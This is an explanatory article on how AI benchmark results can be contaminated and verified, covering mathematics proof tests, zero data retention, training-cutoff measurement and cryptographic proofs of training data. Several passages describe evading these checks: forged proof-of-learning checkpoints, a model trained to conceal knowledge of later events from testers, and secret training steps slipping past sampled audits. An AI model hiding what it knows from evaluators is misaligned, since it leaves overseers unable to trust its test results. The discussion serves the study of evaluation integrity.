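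The organisers also could not tell how much people had helped the models. OpenAI said its models had worked with "expert feedback" from mathematicians. Google said nobody had intervened, but outsiders could not check this. In *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Howlett (2026) reports that five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google DeepMind's appeared correct. Together they covered as many as eight problems, at least partially, while public models had managed only three.

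### The organisers run the test

For the second batch, the organisers kept the questions secret too, and ran every system themselves. Under the new rules, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), contributors could discuss a candidate problem with an AI system only under *zero data retention*, where the provider promises not to store what users send or what the model replies. Each contributor supplied a proof of at most eight pages and a statement, written in advance, of what was new about it and how hard the problem was.

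In late April, the contributors tried the candidate problems on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which led the organisers to drop two of them. In one case, a model immediately reduced the problem to a known result. In the other, a model found a reference from which the answer followed quickly, and the author asked to withdraw the problem. The models solved none of the ten remaining problems.

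This is a sensible use of a model, because it may find earlier work the author has overlooked. But the contributors couldn't try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which later took the test, because OpenAI didn't offer it with zero data retention.

Between 28 May and 1 June, the organisers ran four systems on rented computers for up to 24 hours each, with no human help. The systems could fetch papers from the internet. Thirty mathematicians then graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written which. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The best system solved six, according to Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*.

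The organisers accepted only public models, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that they turned down offers to test internal ones. The results may therefore understate what AI companies could do at the time, but outsiders can see what the organisers tested.

Problem 2 tested whether an unpublished answer is really unavailable. Its author, Richard Schwartz, had recently proved that a smooth paper Möbius strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. The new problem asked for a similar result about surfaces made of flat triangles. Schwartz wrote beforehand that a model would have to find its own proof or translate his earlier one. He expected that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could do this fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years.

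Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his proof. Several solutions copied phrases from his paper line by line, and even its labels, without citing it. The answer had not been published, but most of the method was already in print. Schwartz had described this possibility in advance, so nobody could accuse him of belittling the result after seeing it.

The organisers ran a third batch in October 2026, with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a program that coordinates several models, solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved none. Every problem was solved by at least one system.

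According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the referees this time scored the attribution of earlier work separately from correctness. They found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. When citations are missing, readers have to search for earlier work themselves, as Kolda did, to see how much of a solution was already available. The next batch is due in January 2027.

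### Who can check zero data retention?

Robinson (2026) says in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that zero data retention has exceptions that vary by provider. A customer can read the contract but can't see the provider's servers, and the model's replies look the same whether or not the provider stores them. An auditor could inspect the servers, but only some of them and only for a limited time.

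A request may also pass through several companies. First Proof's contributors used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, so they had to trust both OpenRouter and those companies.

In November 2026 the software company Notion said that one of its providers, Fireworks AI, had broken such a promise. Notion used Fireworks to run AI models and to analyse how customers used its chatbot (Robinson, 2026, *Notion AI chats surface in Fireworks breach, testing what zero retention covers*). Intruders broke into Fireworks' systems in October and reached a dataset containing chats from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Notion says that Fireworks had agreed in its contract to keep no data, but that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used" (quoted in KIberblick, 2026, *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*).

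This account comes only from Notion, since Fireworks' public bulletins don't address the claim. Fireworks had said in October that it doesn't keep prompts and outputs by default. Notion says the chats did not include user or workspace names. That gives customers some protection, but it would not protect an exam question, which is just as useful without a name.

Notion learned about the stored chats only while investigating the breach. If a provider quietly kept a benchmark's questions and nobody broke in, the organiser would probably never find out. Zero data retention is still better than 30 days of storage because it gives the provider a legal reason to delete the questions, but a promise not to store them doesn't prove that a model never trained on them.

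### Private test sets

First Proof publishes its problems after each test, so it needs new ones every time. Alternatively, a third party can keep the questions and answers private and reuse them. This saves a lot of work, but readers have to trust the third party for as long as the benchmark is in use.

The best-known dispute about such a set concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of several hundred difficult mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it hadn't known.

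In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions in the FrontierMath benchmark. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Abouzaid and colleagues note that FrontierMath's answers are numbers or formulas that a computer can grade, which also makes the problems convenient for training.

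Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. The released version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but it was a different version from the one OpenAI had announced, and the problem set and the amount of computing also differed. A company can also benefit from a test without training on it, for example by choosing the version of a model that does best on the problems.

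As a remedy, Epoch AI withheld about 50 of the problems from OpenAI. A model that had memorised the others should do worse on the withheld ones. But suppose a model solves 25% of 250 accessible problems and 15% of 50 withheld ones. The standard error of that 10-point gap is 5.7 points, so chance could explain it. A withheld set of 50 is therefore large enough to detect blatant memorisation, but too small to reliably detect a modest advantage.

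Even an organisation with no ties to AI companies has to give a model the questions to test it. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer could record them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot in which Google and several outside organisations tried to prevent this by running a Gemini Flash Lite model in secure hardware designed so that Google couldn't see the test questions and the evaluators couldn't see the model.

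OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that an earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2024 used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. Using a confidential model and confidential questions was therefore progress. But the hardware belonged to Google's own cloud service, so evaluators still had to trust its design. Secure hardware protects the questions only during the test, and it can't show whether the person who wrote them took one from an old textbook.

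### Questions about the future

A test doesn't need to keep its answers secret if it asks about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, a public benchmark that began in 2024, uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when the models submit their forecasts. Tao and colleagues found that date-filtered searches about past events often gave away the outcome, and asking about future events also avoids this problem.

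In a forecasting test, the company whose model makes the forecasts, not the organiser, has to commit to them. Before the deadline, it can either send them to the organiser or publish a hash of them. The hash needs a salt, because a probability in whole percentages has only 101 possible values. Readers also have to know that the company didn't commit to many sets of forecasts and reveal only the best.

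The organiser has to choose the questions carefully, because somebody may already know the outcome of a "future" event. An unemployment figure due on Friday may be on a statistician's computer by Wednesday. The organiser also has to decide disputed outcomes fairly, which is easier if the question names an official source in advance.

Forecasting tests are slow and noisy. If a model assigns a 70% probability to each of many events, and 70% of them happen, its average Brier score is 0.21. With 100 unrelated questions, the standard error is 0.018, so that model would be hard to distinguish from one whose true average is 0.19. Comparing models on the same questions helps, but many outcomes in the news are related, which makes 100 questions about them less informative than 100 unrelated ones.

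The designs require trust in different people:

| Design | Why the model shouldn't have the answer | What readers have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commit and reveal | The organiser hasn't published it | That the organiser kept it secret and nobody else published it |
| Private test set | A third party guards it | The third party, and every company that has access |
| Private set in secure hardware | The company can't read the questions | The third party and the hardware |
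| Future events | Nobody knows it yet | Whoever records the forecasts and decides the outcomes |

Open mathematical problems give weaker assurance than future events that a test's answers were unavailable. A genuine page from 2021 can't report the result of an election held in 2027, but it might contain the solution to a problem that everyone thinks is open. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, built a test from 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and they acknowledge that controlled conditions don't remove the risk of contamination by earlier literature.

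## Can an outsider check a model's training cutoff?

Suppose the combinatorics page first went online in September 2025. The company says its model's training data ends in June 2025. If that is true, the model could not have learned the proof from the page in training. But usually only the developer knows how accurate such a date is.

The *reported cutoff* is the date a developer gives for the end of a model's training data. The *effective cutoff* is the date at which the model's knowledge of a particular source actually ends. A single model can have one effective cutoff for Wikipedia and another for the *New York Times*.

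### One model, several dates

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns from a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. Later training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, using examples that people or other models may have written many months after the pretraining cutoff. A company could truthfully report a pretraining cutoff of June 2025 and still use math problems from November 2025 in later training.

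Some developers, including Anthropic, publish two dates: the end of the training data and an earlier date up to which the model's knowledge is reliable. The dates differ partly because people keep writing about an event for years, so data collected in June contains far less about that May than about May of the previous year. The earlier date is more useful to someone looking for current tax rules, but the later one matters in a dispute about copying, because a model can learn a proof published in a month that its training data barely covers.

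Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much. It can't look through its training data, so its answer may come from later training, from hidden instructions that contain the date, or from old web pages in which other chatbots described themselves. Even a correct answer gives only the reported cutoff. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), a post by Ai2, the research institute behind the open Olmo models, reports that a model's knowledge of a topic is often much older than the date it gives.

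Models are also bad at recognising when something is newer than their training data. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether models could spot invented references in scientific papers. Most tended to flag real papers as fake if they had appeared after the model's cutoff. Reminding a model of its cutoff reduced these mistakes, but mostly because the model then declined to judge.

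### Which version of Wikipedia does a model know best?

A better method is to test a model on dated versions of the same document. If it trained mostly on copies of an article from before July 2019, it should find "the prime minister is Theresa May" more predictable than the same sentence with Boris Johnson's name. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, turned this idea into a measurement. They collected 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, each in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023, and calculated each version's *perplexity*:

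exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*),

where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the words or word pieces in the text. Lower perplexity means that the model found the text more predictable. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average was the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

| Models | Wikipedia text in the training data | Best-fitting version |
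|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo | A full copy from March 2020, included three times | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | A full copy from March 2023, plus copies in web crawls | Mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | None from Wikipedia's own site, but copies in web crawls | About January 2020 |

RedPajama's best fit was almost four years older than the newest Wikipedia text in its training data. That data is public, so Cheng and colleagues could search it for the reason. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents they found were versions from before 2023.

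New web crawls contain a lot of old text, because websites copy Wikipedia articles and don't update them. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site from the training data, but the model still learned old versions of its articles from copies on other sites.

The other cause is that deduplication programs miss many duplicates. The developers of C4, a widely used dataset, tried to keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage, but Cheng and colleagues found two documents in it that shared such a passage and differed only in their spacing. Removing duplicates can even make a model's knowledge older. Deduplication removed the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia from the training data for one version of Pythia, but many older copies remained, and the best fit moved to an earlier date.

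These models are long out of date, but the web still contains old copies, so newer models may have the same problem. A limitation that matters more in a dispute about copying is that the method finds the version a model has learned best, not the newest text in its training data. Anyone who took RedPajama's mid-2019 result as the end of its training data would have been wrong by almost four years.

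The tester also needs the model's probabilities for a text they choose, which many commercial services don't provide. Marone told Ai2 that the team had tried the method on some closed models but couldn't verify the results.

### What does a model remember about the economy?

Training cutoffs matter to economists who test models' forecasts on past events. A model given a central bank's statement from 2021 may have been trained on text reporting that inflation rose in 2022, so an impressive forecast may only be recall. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tried to measure this recall using the 429 statements and minutes that the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee released from February 2000 to January 2026.

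To test memory separately from reading, they also asked questions that contained only a date. For each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, they asked whether the first official estimate of US growth was above or below an annual rate of 2%. They then compared the model's probabilities for "above" and "below".

They scored the answers by AUC, which here is the chance that a model leans more towards "above" for a randomly chosen quarter with strong growth than for one with weak growth. As before, random guessing gives about 0.5.

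For comparison, Arunkumar and colleagues used models whose training data ended before the outcomes. ChronoGPT is a family of small models with a training cutoff at the end of each year from 1999 to 2024, so the researchers could put each question to a version from before the outcome. They also used DatedGPT, a similar family with versions for 2013 to 2024, and tested some versions of both families on every question. The table shows some of the results.

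| Model | Outcomes it could have learned | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, always a version from before the outcome | None | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT ending in 2011 | 47 of 100 | 0.64 |
| ChronoGPT ending in 2024 | 99 of 100 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, released in 2024 | Probably most | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, released in 2024 | Probably most | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B, released in 2024 | Probably most | 0.83 |

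The version ending in 2011 might have memorized some of the 47 quarters before its cutoff, but it also scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, which came after its training data ended. The version ending in 2019 scored 0.70 on later quarters, although there were only 21 of them.

A model can have an AUC above 0.5 without having been trained on any of the answers, because good and bad years come in clusters. Suppose growth was strong in 30 of the 50 later quarters and 20 of the 50 earlier ones. A model that gave "above" the same higher probability in every later quarter, for whatever reason, would have an AUC of 0.60. A model's AUC should therefore be compared with the AUCs of models whose training data can't include the answers, rather than with 0.5.

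By that standard, six of the seven modern models that Arunkumar and colleagues tested remembered the outcomes. They scored higher than the ChronoGPT versions with training cutoffs before each outcome, even after a correction for seven comparisons. The six seem to have learned which years had strong growth.

A second question, whether the committee had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date, was not a useful test of memory. DatedGPT versions with training cutoffs before the decisions scored 0.79 on 31 of them, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Without that comparison, Qwen2.5-14B's score of 0.95 would look like excellent evidence of memory.

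### A year missing from an open corpus

Arunkumar and colleagues also tried membership inference, which uses a model's probabilities to estimate whether it was trained on a text. The scores mostly reflected a document's date and type. For the ChronoGPT version whose training data ends in 2011, average word probabilities made documents from after the cutoff look more familiar than those from before it, with an AUC of 0.16. The Federal Reserve's language had changed over the decades, and the newer style was easier for the model to predict.

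The researchers could check the open model OLMo-2 directly, because anyone can search the corpus from the first stage of its pretraining. The Federal Reserve's committee repeats whole sentences from one statement to the next, so they searched only for 14-word passages that appeared in no earlier Federal Reserve document. The corpus contained such passages from 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and from none released from 2023 on. The latest document with a match was the statement of 2 November 2022.

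The documentation for OLMo-2's base version gives a cutoff of December 2023, about a year later. The researchers tested the instruction-following version, whose documentation gives no cutoff. OLMo-2 may still have been trained on newer Federal Reserve text in a different form or at a later stage.

The corpus search also showed that the membership scores were weak evidence of what was in the corpus. Among documents of the same type and year, Min-K%, which scores a text by its least likely words, had an AUC of only 0.54 for detecting which ones were in OLMo-2's corpus. It did fairly well across all documents, but nearly all statements were in the corpus while most minutes were not, and Min-K% could easily tell the two types apart.

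The study left several questions open:

- Do modern models remember individual quarters, or only good and bad years? Few years contained both outcomes, so there was too little data to tell.
- Do larger models remember more than small ones? The seven modern models scored 0.02 to 0.19 higher than the ChronoGPT version ending in 2024, but none of the differences remained significant after correction.
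- Do the small models remember any outcomes? Five versions of ChronoGPT and DatedGPT had enough quarters on both sides of their cutoffs for a comparison. Only two did better on the earlier quarters, and the uncertainty was large for all five.
- Does memory improve forecasts? The researchers fed each model's reading of the latest document into a program that estimated current growth. Models that could know the outcomes changed its typical error by between 0.9% for the worse and 3.4% for the better. With only 50 quarters, the test could reliably detect only improvements of about 9 to 13%.

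The forecasting result is particularly weak evidence against memory. Whether the models seemed to help depended on whether the researchers left out 2020 or 2021, and even without those years, the growth program did no better than the average of past growth.

### Models built to stop at a date

Developers can try to avoid the problem by training a model only on text from before a chosen date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or word pieces) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Such a model can't have memorised a modern programming test. After seeing a few examples, talkie solved some simple Python problems, though only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples.

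But when the researchers asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several laws from his New Deal. Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so the model could have guessed his name, but not the names of the laws. The largest version also gave some correct details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues are therefore too confident when they call such models "contamination-free by construction".

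In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost all from Harvard Library's books. They tested it and several similar models on events from Wikipedia's timelines, asking each model what had happened and when. The strict score required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed score required only the detail.

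| Model | Earlier events recalled: strict | Earlier events recalled: relaxed | Later events recalled: strict | Later events recalled: relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| 1913 model, best-scoring chat version | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM, text up to 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM showed no knowledge of later events, but it showed almost none of earlier events either, so the result is no evidence of a clean cutoff. The 1913 model's low leak rate is also weak evidence, because the model gave a strictly correct answer for only one in sixteen of the earlier events. Its training data could have covered many later events without this showing in its answers.

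Luo and colleagues also measured how well each model could predict descriptions of events from different decades. The descriptions became less predictable around each model's cutoff, as expected. This is good evidence that most of the training text was old, but an average over hundreds of events can't rule out a few modern documents.

ChronoGPT's cutoffs are much more recent. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested the chat versions on six presidential elections and six major events. Across the yearly versions, the models correctly completed 67 of 83 prompts about presidents and 76 of 80 about events from before their cutoffs, and none about later ones. The high scores on the past make this a better test than TimeCapsuleLLM's, but it covers only twelve famous facts.

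A strict cutoff also leaves less text to learn from. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained larger models with yearly cutoffs on a trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Their best model averaged 58.1% on seven standard tests, against 48.9% for ChronoGPT. On the four tests where they also had scores for DatedGPT, their model averaged about 60% and DatedGPT 53%. Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size without a strict cutoff, averaged 69.2% on all seven. Kelly and colleagues conclude that a strict cutoff reduces performance "very little", but the 11-point gap between their model and Gemma seems larger than that.

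### How does later text get in?

Later text gets into a training set most simply when it carries the wrong date. Luo and colleagues asked the 1913 model when Czechoslovakia was founded, and it answered 27 November 1918, which is the right year but the wrong day. They traced the likely source to a series on American mineral resources. Harvard's catalogue dated every volume by the year the series began, 1882, so a volume that described the new republic had passed the date filter. An earlier version of the model had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

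Even recent official documents can have wrong dates. In their raw data, Arunkumar and colleagues found 28 files of Federal Reserve minutes dated to an earlier conference call. The real minutes came out 3 to 66 days later.

A correct date doesn't help if someone has added to the text since. A modern edition of an old novel may have a new introduction and footnotes, and a scanned book may contain a library's ownership stamp. Luo and colleagues note that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google".

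Levine and colleagues found that models trained on scanned pages transcribed by conventional software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Modern AI models transcribe the scans more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which defeats the purpose of training on old text. Levine and colleagues are therefore developing their own transcription system.

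Later training can bring in modern text even if the pretraining data contained none, because developers often use existing models to write or judge the examples. Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade talkie's answers and then trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After the grading stage, a smaller version of talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of modern web articles.

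### How well do the filters work?

For talkie, Levine and colleagues built a classifier to detect anachronistic words and phrases, and removed whole documents that it flagged. The New Deal answer shows that it missed some. Luo and colleagues mostly used rules that deleted web addresses, library stamps and publishers' details. Those rules couldn't catch a volume from 1918 that the catalogue dated to 1882.

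A filter that removes nearly all modern text can still leave a lot of it. If 0.1% of the 1913 model's corpus dated from after 1913, the model would have trained on 54 million tokens of later text, enough to fill several hundred books.

For later training, Luo and colleagues used an unusually strict filter. The model's example answers could contain only words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the first 1,000 questions for these answers, and people checked them for knowledge from after 1913. The researchers then trained the 1913 model to write the rest. This keeps out most modern vocabulary, but a modern model still influenced the questions.

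For ChronoGPT, He and colleagues instead started from existing collections of instructions and answers, including about 67,000 examples generated by GPT-3. GPT-4.1 then checked each example for anything that people could not have known, or that had not yet become important, before 2000. The researchers kept only those it passed with the highest confidence. Even the version with a 1999 cutoff therefore learned from text that a model wrote two decades later. That text contained no later facts if the filter worked. However, the researchers acknowledge that GPT-4.1 could have made mistakes and that some pretraining documents may have wrong dates.

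Web crawls make it easier to keep later text out of training data. A page that Common Crawl saved in 2015 can't contain text from 2016, whatever date it displays. A developer who relies on the crawl date may exclude some old pages that the crawler found late, but won't let in newer pages with false early dates.

### Can a model ignore what it knows?

Training a new model for every date is expensive, so researchers often tell an existing model to answer as if it were an earlier day. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of doing this on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For questions about stock prices and events, it first checked that the model knew the answer without a cutoff, since otherwise the model would have had nothing to ignore.

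An explicit instruction not to use later information sometimes helped a lot, reducing GPT-4o's leak rate on stock prices from 87% to 7%. But Gemini still gave the exact dates of future events in 98% of cases when the cutoff was a week before the event. On requests for notable papers published before a given date, no method brought any model's leak rate below 38%.

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the event questions with newer models. GPT-5.4 leaked on 22% of them, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 42%. The instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" worked better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and both worked better before the question than after it.

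Some of these leaks may be guesses. GPT-5.4 leaked on about 50% of questions when the cutoff was one day before the event but only 7% when it was 30 days before. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty with events close to the cutoff. But a model that knew nothing and answered "tomorrow" would count as leaking every time when the gap was one day. Gemini's 41% at a gap of 30 days is much harder to explain by guessing.

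Ding and colleagues then trained two small models to criticise answers that used later information. The smaller model's leak rate on the event questions fell from 77% to under 1%. When the model had to write facts about a topic, the rate fell only from 22% to 14%. This kind of training changes which facts a model uses in its answers, but the model's original training data still included the later facts.

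### One later fact against a thousand failed questions

A single later fact can refute a reported cutoff. If the company's model, with web search turned off, could describe an unexpected earthquake from August 2025, then some stage of its training must have included text from after June. This works only if the model couldn't have predicted the fact, guessed it or found it in the question. If a tester gave the model the year of 1,000 events and asked for the exact day of each, about three answers would be correct by luck, so a correct date should come with other details. Even then, the fact would show only that the reported cutoff was wrong, not that the model was trained on the combinatorics page.

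Failed questions can't prove a cutoff in the same way. Let *q* be the share of later events that appear in the training data if there was a leak, and *r* the chance that the model correctly answers a question about an event it has read about. If the questions are independent, *n* failures multiply the odds of a leak by

(1 − *qr*)ⁿ.

Suppose that *r* is 6.2%, the 1913 model's strict score on earlier events. If a leak would have covered all later events, 50 failures would reduce the odds of a leak to about 4% of their original value. If it would have covered only one event in a thousand, 1,000 failures would reduce the odds only to 94%. With a much better model that recalled 90% of what it had read, the same 1,000 failures would reduce them to about 41%.

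By asking a model about famous events, an outsider can show fairly well that its developer didn't train on another whole year of the web. The answers give almost no evidence about whether the training data included one obscure page from September 2025.

A developer could also train its model to withhold later facts. Liu and colleagues warn that their test data could help someone build a model that conceals its use of future knowledge. Such a model would fail every question about events after June 2025, just as it would if its training data had really ended then. An outsider would need evidence about the training data to confirm the company's claimed cutoff.

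## Can a developer prove what a model was trained on?

A developer can easily prove that it had a particular dataset on a particular day. Proving that a model learned from that dataset and nothing else is much harder, and no developer has publicly done so for a model close in size to today's leading ones.

### Hashing the data before training

In June 2025, the company in the combinatorics dispute could have taken these steps:

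1. Hash every document in its training data.
2. Combine the hashes in a Merkle tree and anchor the root before training starts.
3. Hash the finished model's *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, and publish that hash with the root.

The data would stay secret. If the tree held ten billion documents, the company would need 34 hashes, or about 1.1 kilobytes, to prove later that any one of them was in it.

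The anchored root also gives a latest possible date for every document in the dataset. If somebody first wrote the combinatorics page in September 2025, it can't be in a dataset whose root dates from June, and the company wouldn't have to search for it. A page from 2021 could be in the dataset, so the company would have to prove it is missing.

But these steps don't connect the data to the model. The company could anchor a clean dataset, then train on that dataset plus a million mathematics pages it never hashed. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a Merkle tree of documents and a chained log of the training. It acknowledges that these protect the records but don't prove that the training happened as recorded.

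One root isn't enough for a modern model either, because later training often uses text that doesn't exist when pretraining begins, such as the model's own attempts at mathematics problems. The company would have to anchor a new root for each batch of such text.

### Replaying parts of the training

A verifier could repeat the whole training run and compare the weights, but this would cost as much as the original. Even a faithful repeat wouldn't produce exactly the same weights, because of small rounding differences between runs.

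*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, proposed repeating only parts of the training run. The trainer saves *checkpoints*, copies of the weights at regular intervals, and records which data it used between them. The verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and accepts the record if each result is close enough to the next checkpoint. They argued that training is hard to run backwards, so a false series of checkpoints would take at least as much work to produce as a real one.

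Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed that this was wrong in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. They started from a finished model, invented the earlier checkpoints, and adjusted the training examples until a training step on them led from one invented checkpoint to the next. This produced a valid record with much less computation than honest training.

Jia and colleagues also had a different problem in mind. According to *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), they mainly wanted to help a model's owner prove ownership against a thief. A thief would want to spend less than the owner did, but a developer that wants to hide its data already has the trained model and might spend a great deal on false records.

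### Does a model remember what it just read?

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adapted the idea to this problem, which they call proof-of-training-data. The developer gives the verifier its data, code and checkpoints. To prevent the attacks on proof-of-learning, a hash of the dataset determines the random choices in training. If *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the documents and *r* is a random number, then

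seed = H(H(*d*₁) + H(*d*₂) + … + H(*d*ₙ) + *r*),

where the plus sign again means writing one value after another. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document reshuffles everything, so the developer can't design documents to push the weights in a chosen direction at a chosen moment.

They also found a cheap way to spot invented checkpoints. A model briefly remembers the text it has just learned from. Suppose its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, averages 3.20 on text it has never seen. For one training document, the loss might change like this:

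| Checkpoint | Loss on the document | Advantage over unseen text |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on it | 3.19 | 0.01 |
| Just after | 3.05 | 0.15 |
| Much later | 3.12 | 0.08 |

The advantage should be largest at the checkpoint that follows the document. If the developer made up that checkpoint, the peak will be missing.

Choi and colleagues tried this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. By testing 1% of the data, they could detect false checkpoints and cases where the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of a segment. They estimate that these tests took 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

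The memory test can't find *extra* data, because the verifier doesn't know which text to look for. Repeating a segment can reveal extra data, but only if there is enough of it. A segment in this experiment had about 490 million tokens. The combinatorics page might have 2,000, about four millionths of that, so its effect would probably be too small to distinguish from the rounding differences. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations, which often involve similarly small additions.

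The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts. This gap is more serious than it was in 2023, because developers now rely on reinforcement learning to teach models mathematics.

### A signed log of every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most practical recent version of this approach. A program that runs beside the training software writes a signed record of every step, containing a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the weights before and after. The program also repeats a random 1% of the steps to check them. This made training a model with 2 billion parameters at most 19% slower, a small enough slowdown for many academic projects.

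If the developer secretly changes *k* steps, and the program checks each step with probability *p*, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Steps with secret data | Chance of detection at *p* = 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

Liu and Sharma report that substitutions large enough to poison a model are almost certain to be detected. But a company that added the combinatorics page in a single training step would go undetected 99% of the time. Checking every step would catch it, but would roughly double the cost of training.

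The checking program also runs on the developer's own computers, and the developer must not learn its signing key. Liu and Sharma hide the key by scrambling the program's code and assume that the developer can't forge the program's behaviour. That seems optimistic, because they cite as a basis for their design an early method of hiding keys this way that cryptographers broke in 2004, two years after it appeared. A company accused of copying a famous proof would have a strong reason to try to break Liu and Sharma's design too.

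Replay is more useful when a customer supplies the data and pays another company to do the training. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee repeats random parts of the work, and the trainer gets paid only if every part passes. That deters a trainer from skipping work, but it doesn't help outsiders who suspect the customer.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a calculation has a certain result without revealing the data it used. The developer would commit to its data and weights, then prove that the declared training procedure turns one set of weights into the next. The verifier doesn't have to repeat any training or trust a program on the developer's computer.

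Such proofs can be short because a random test can catch an error in a large calculation. Training consists mostly of matrix multiplications. Suppose the developer claims that A times B equals C:

```
A = [1 2]     B = [2 0]     C = [ 4 4]
    [3 4]         [1 2]         [10 8]

random r = (3, 5)

B times r          = ( 6, 13)
A times that       = (32, 70)
C times r          = (32, 70)
```

The last two lines match. If the 8 in C had been a 9, the last line would read (32, 75), and the verifier would reject the claim. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this test needs about 1,400 times fewer multiplications than repeating the calculation. Real systems use more elaborate tests that work on hidden numbers, but rely on the same idea. The developer has to commit to the numbers before seeing the random test.

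A proof is quick to check but very slow to make. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that these proofs use exact whole-number arithmetic, which AI chips are poorly suited to, and have to account for every intermediate result. Proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters used about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It fitted on one chip only because the software handled the model's layers one at a time.

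Two early systems covered ordinary training, in which every weight can change. The cryptographers' association IACR (2023) announced the first version of *zkDL* (2023), and Kaizen followed in 2024. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves steps of LoRA fine-tuning, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on.

| System | What the proof covers | Largest model | Time per step |
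|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL, first version | A step that can change every weight | 200 million parameters | Under a minute |
| Kaizen | A step that can change every weight | 10 million | About 15 minutes |
| zkLoRA | A step that changes a small add-on | 13 billion | About 4 minutes |

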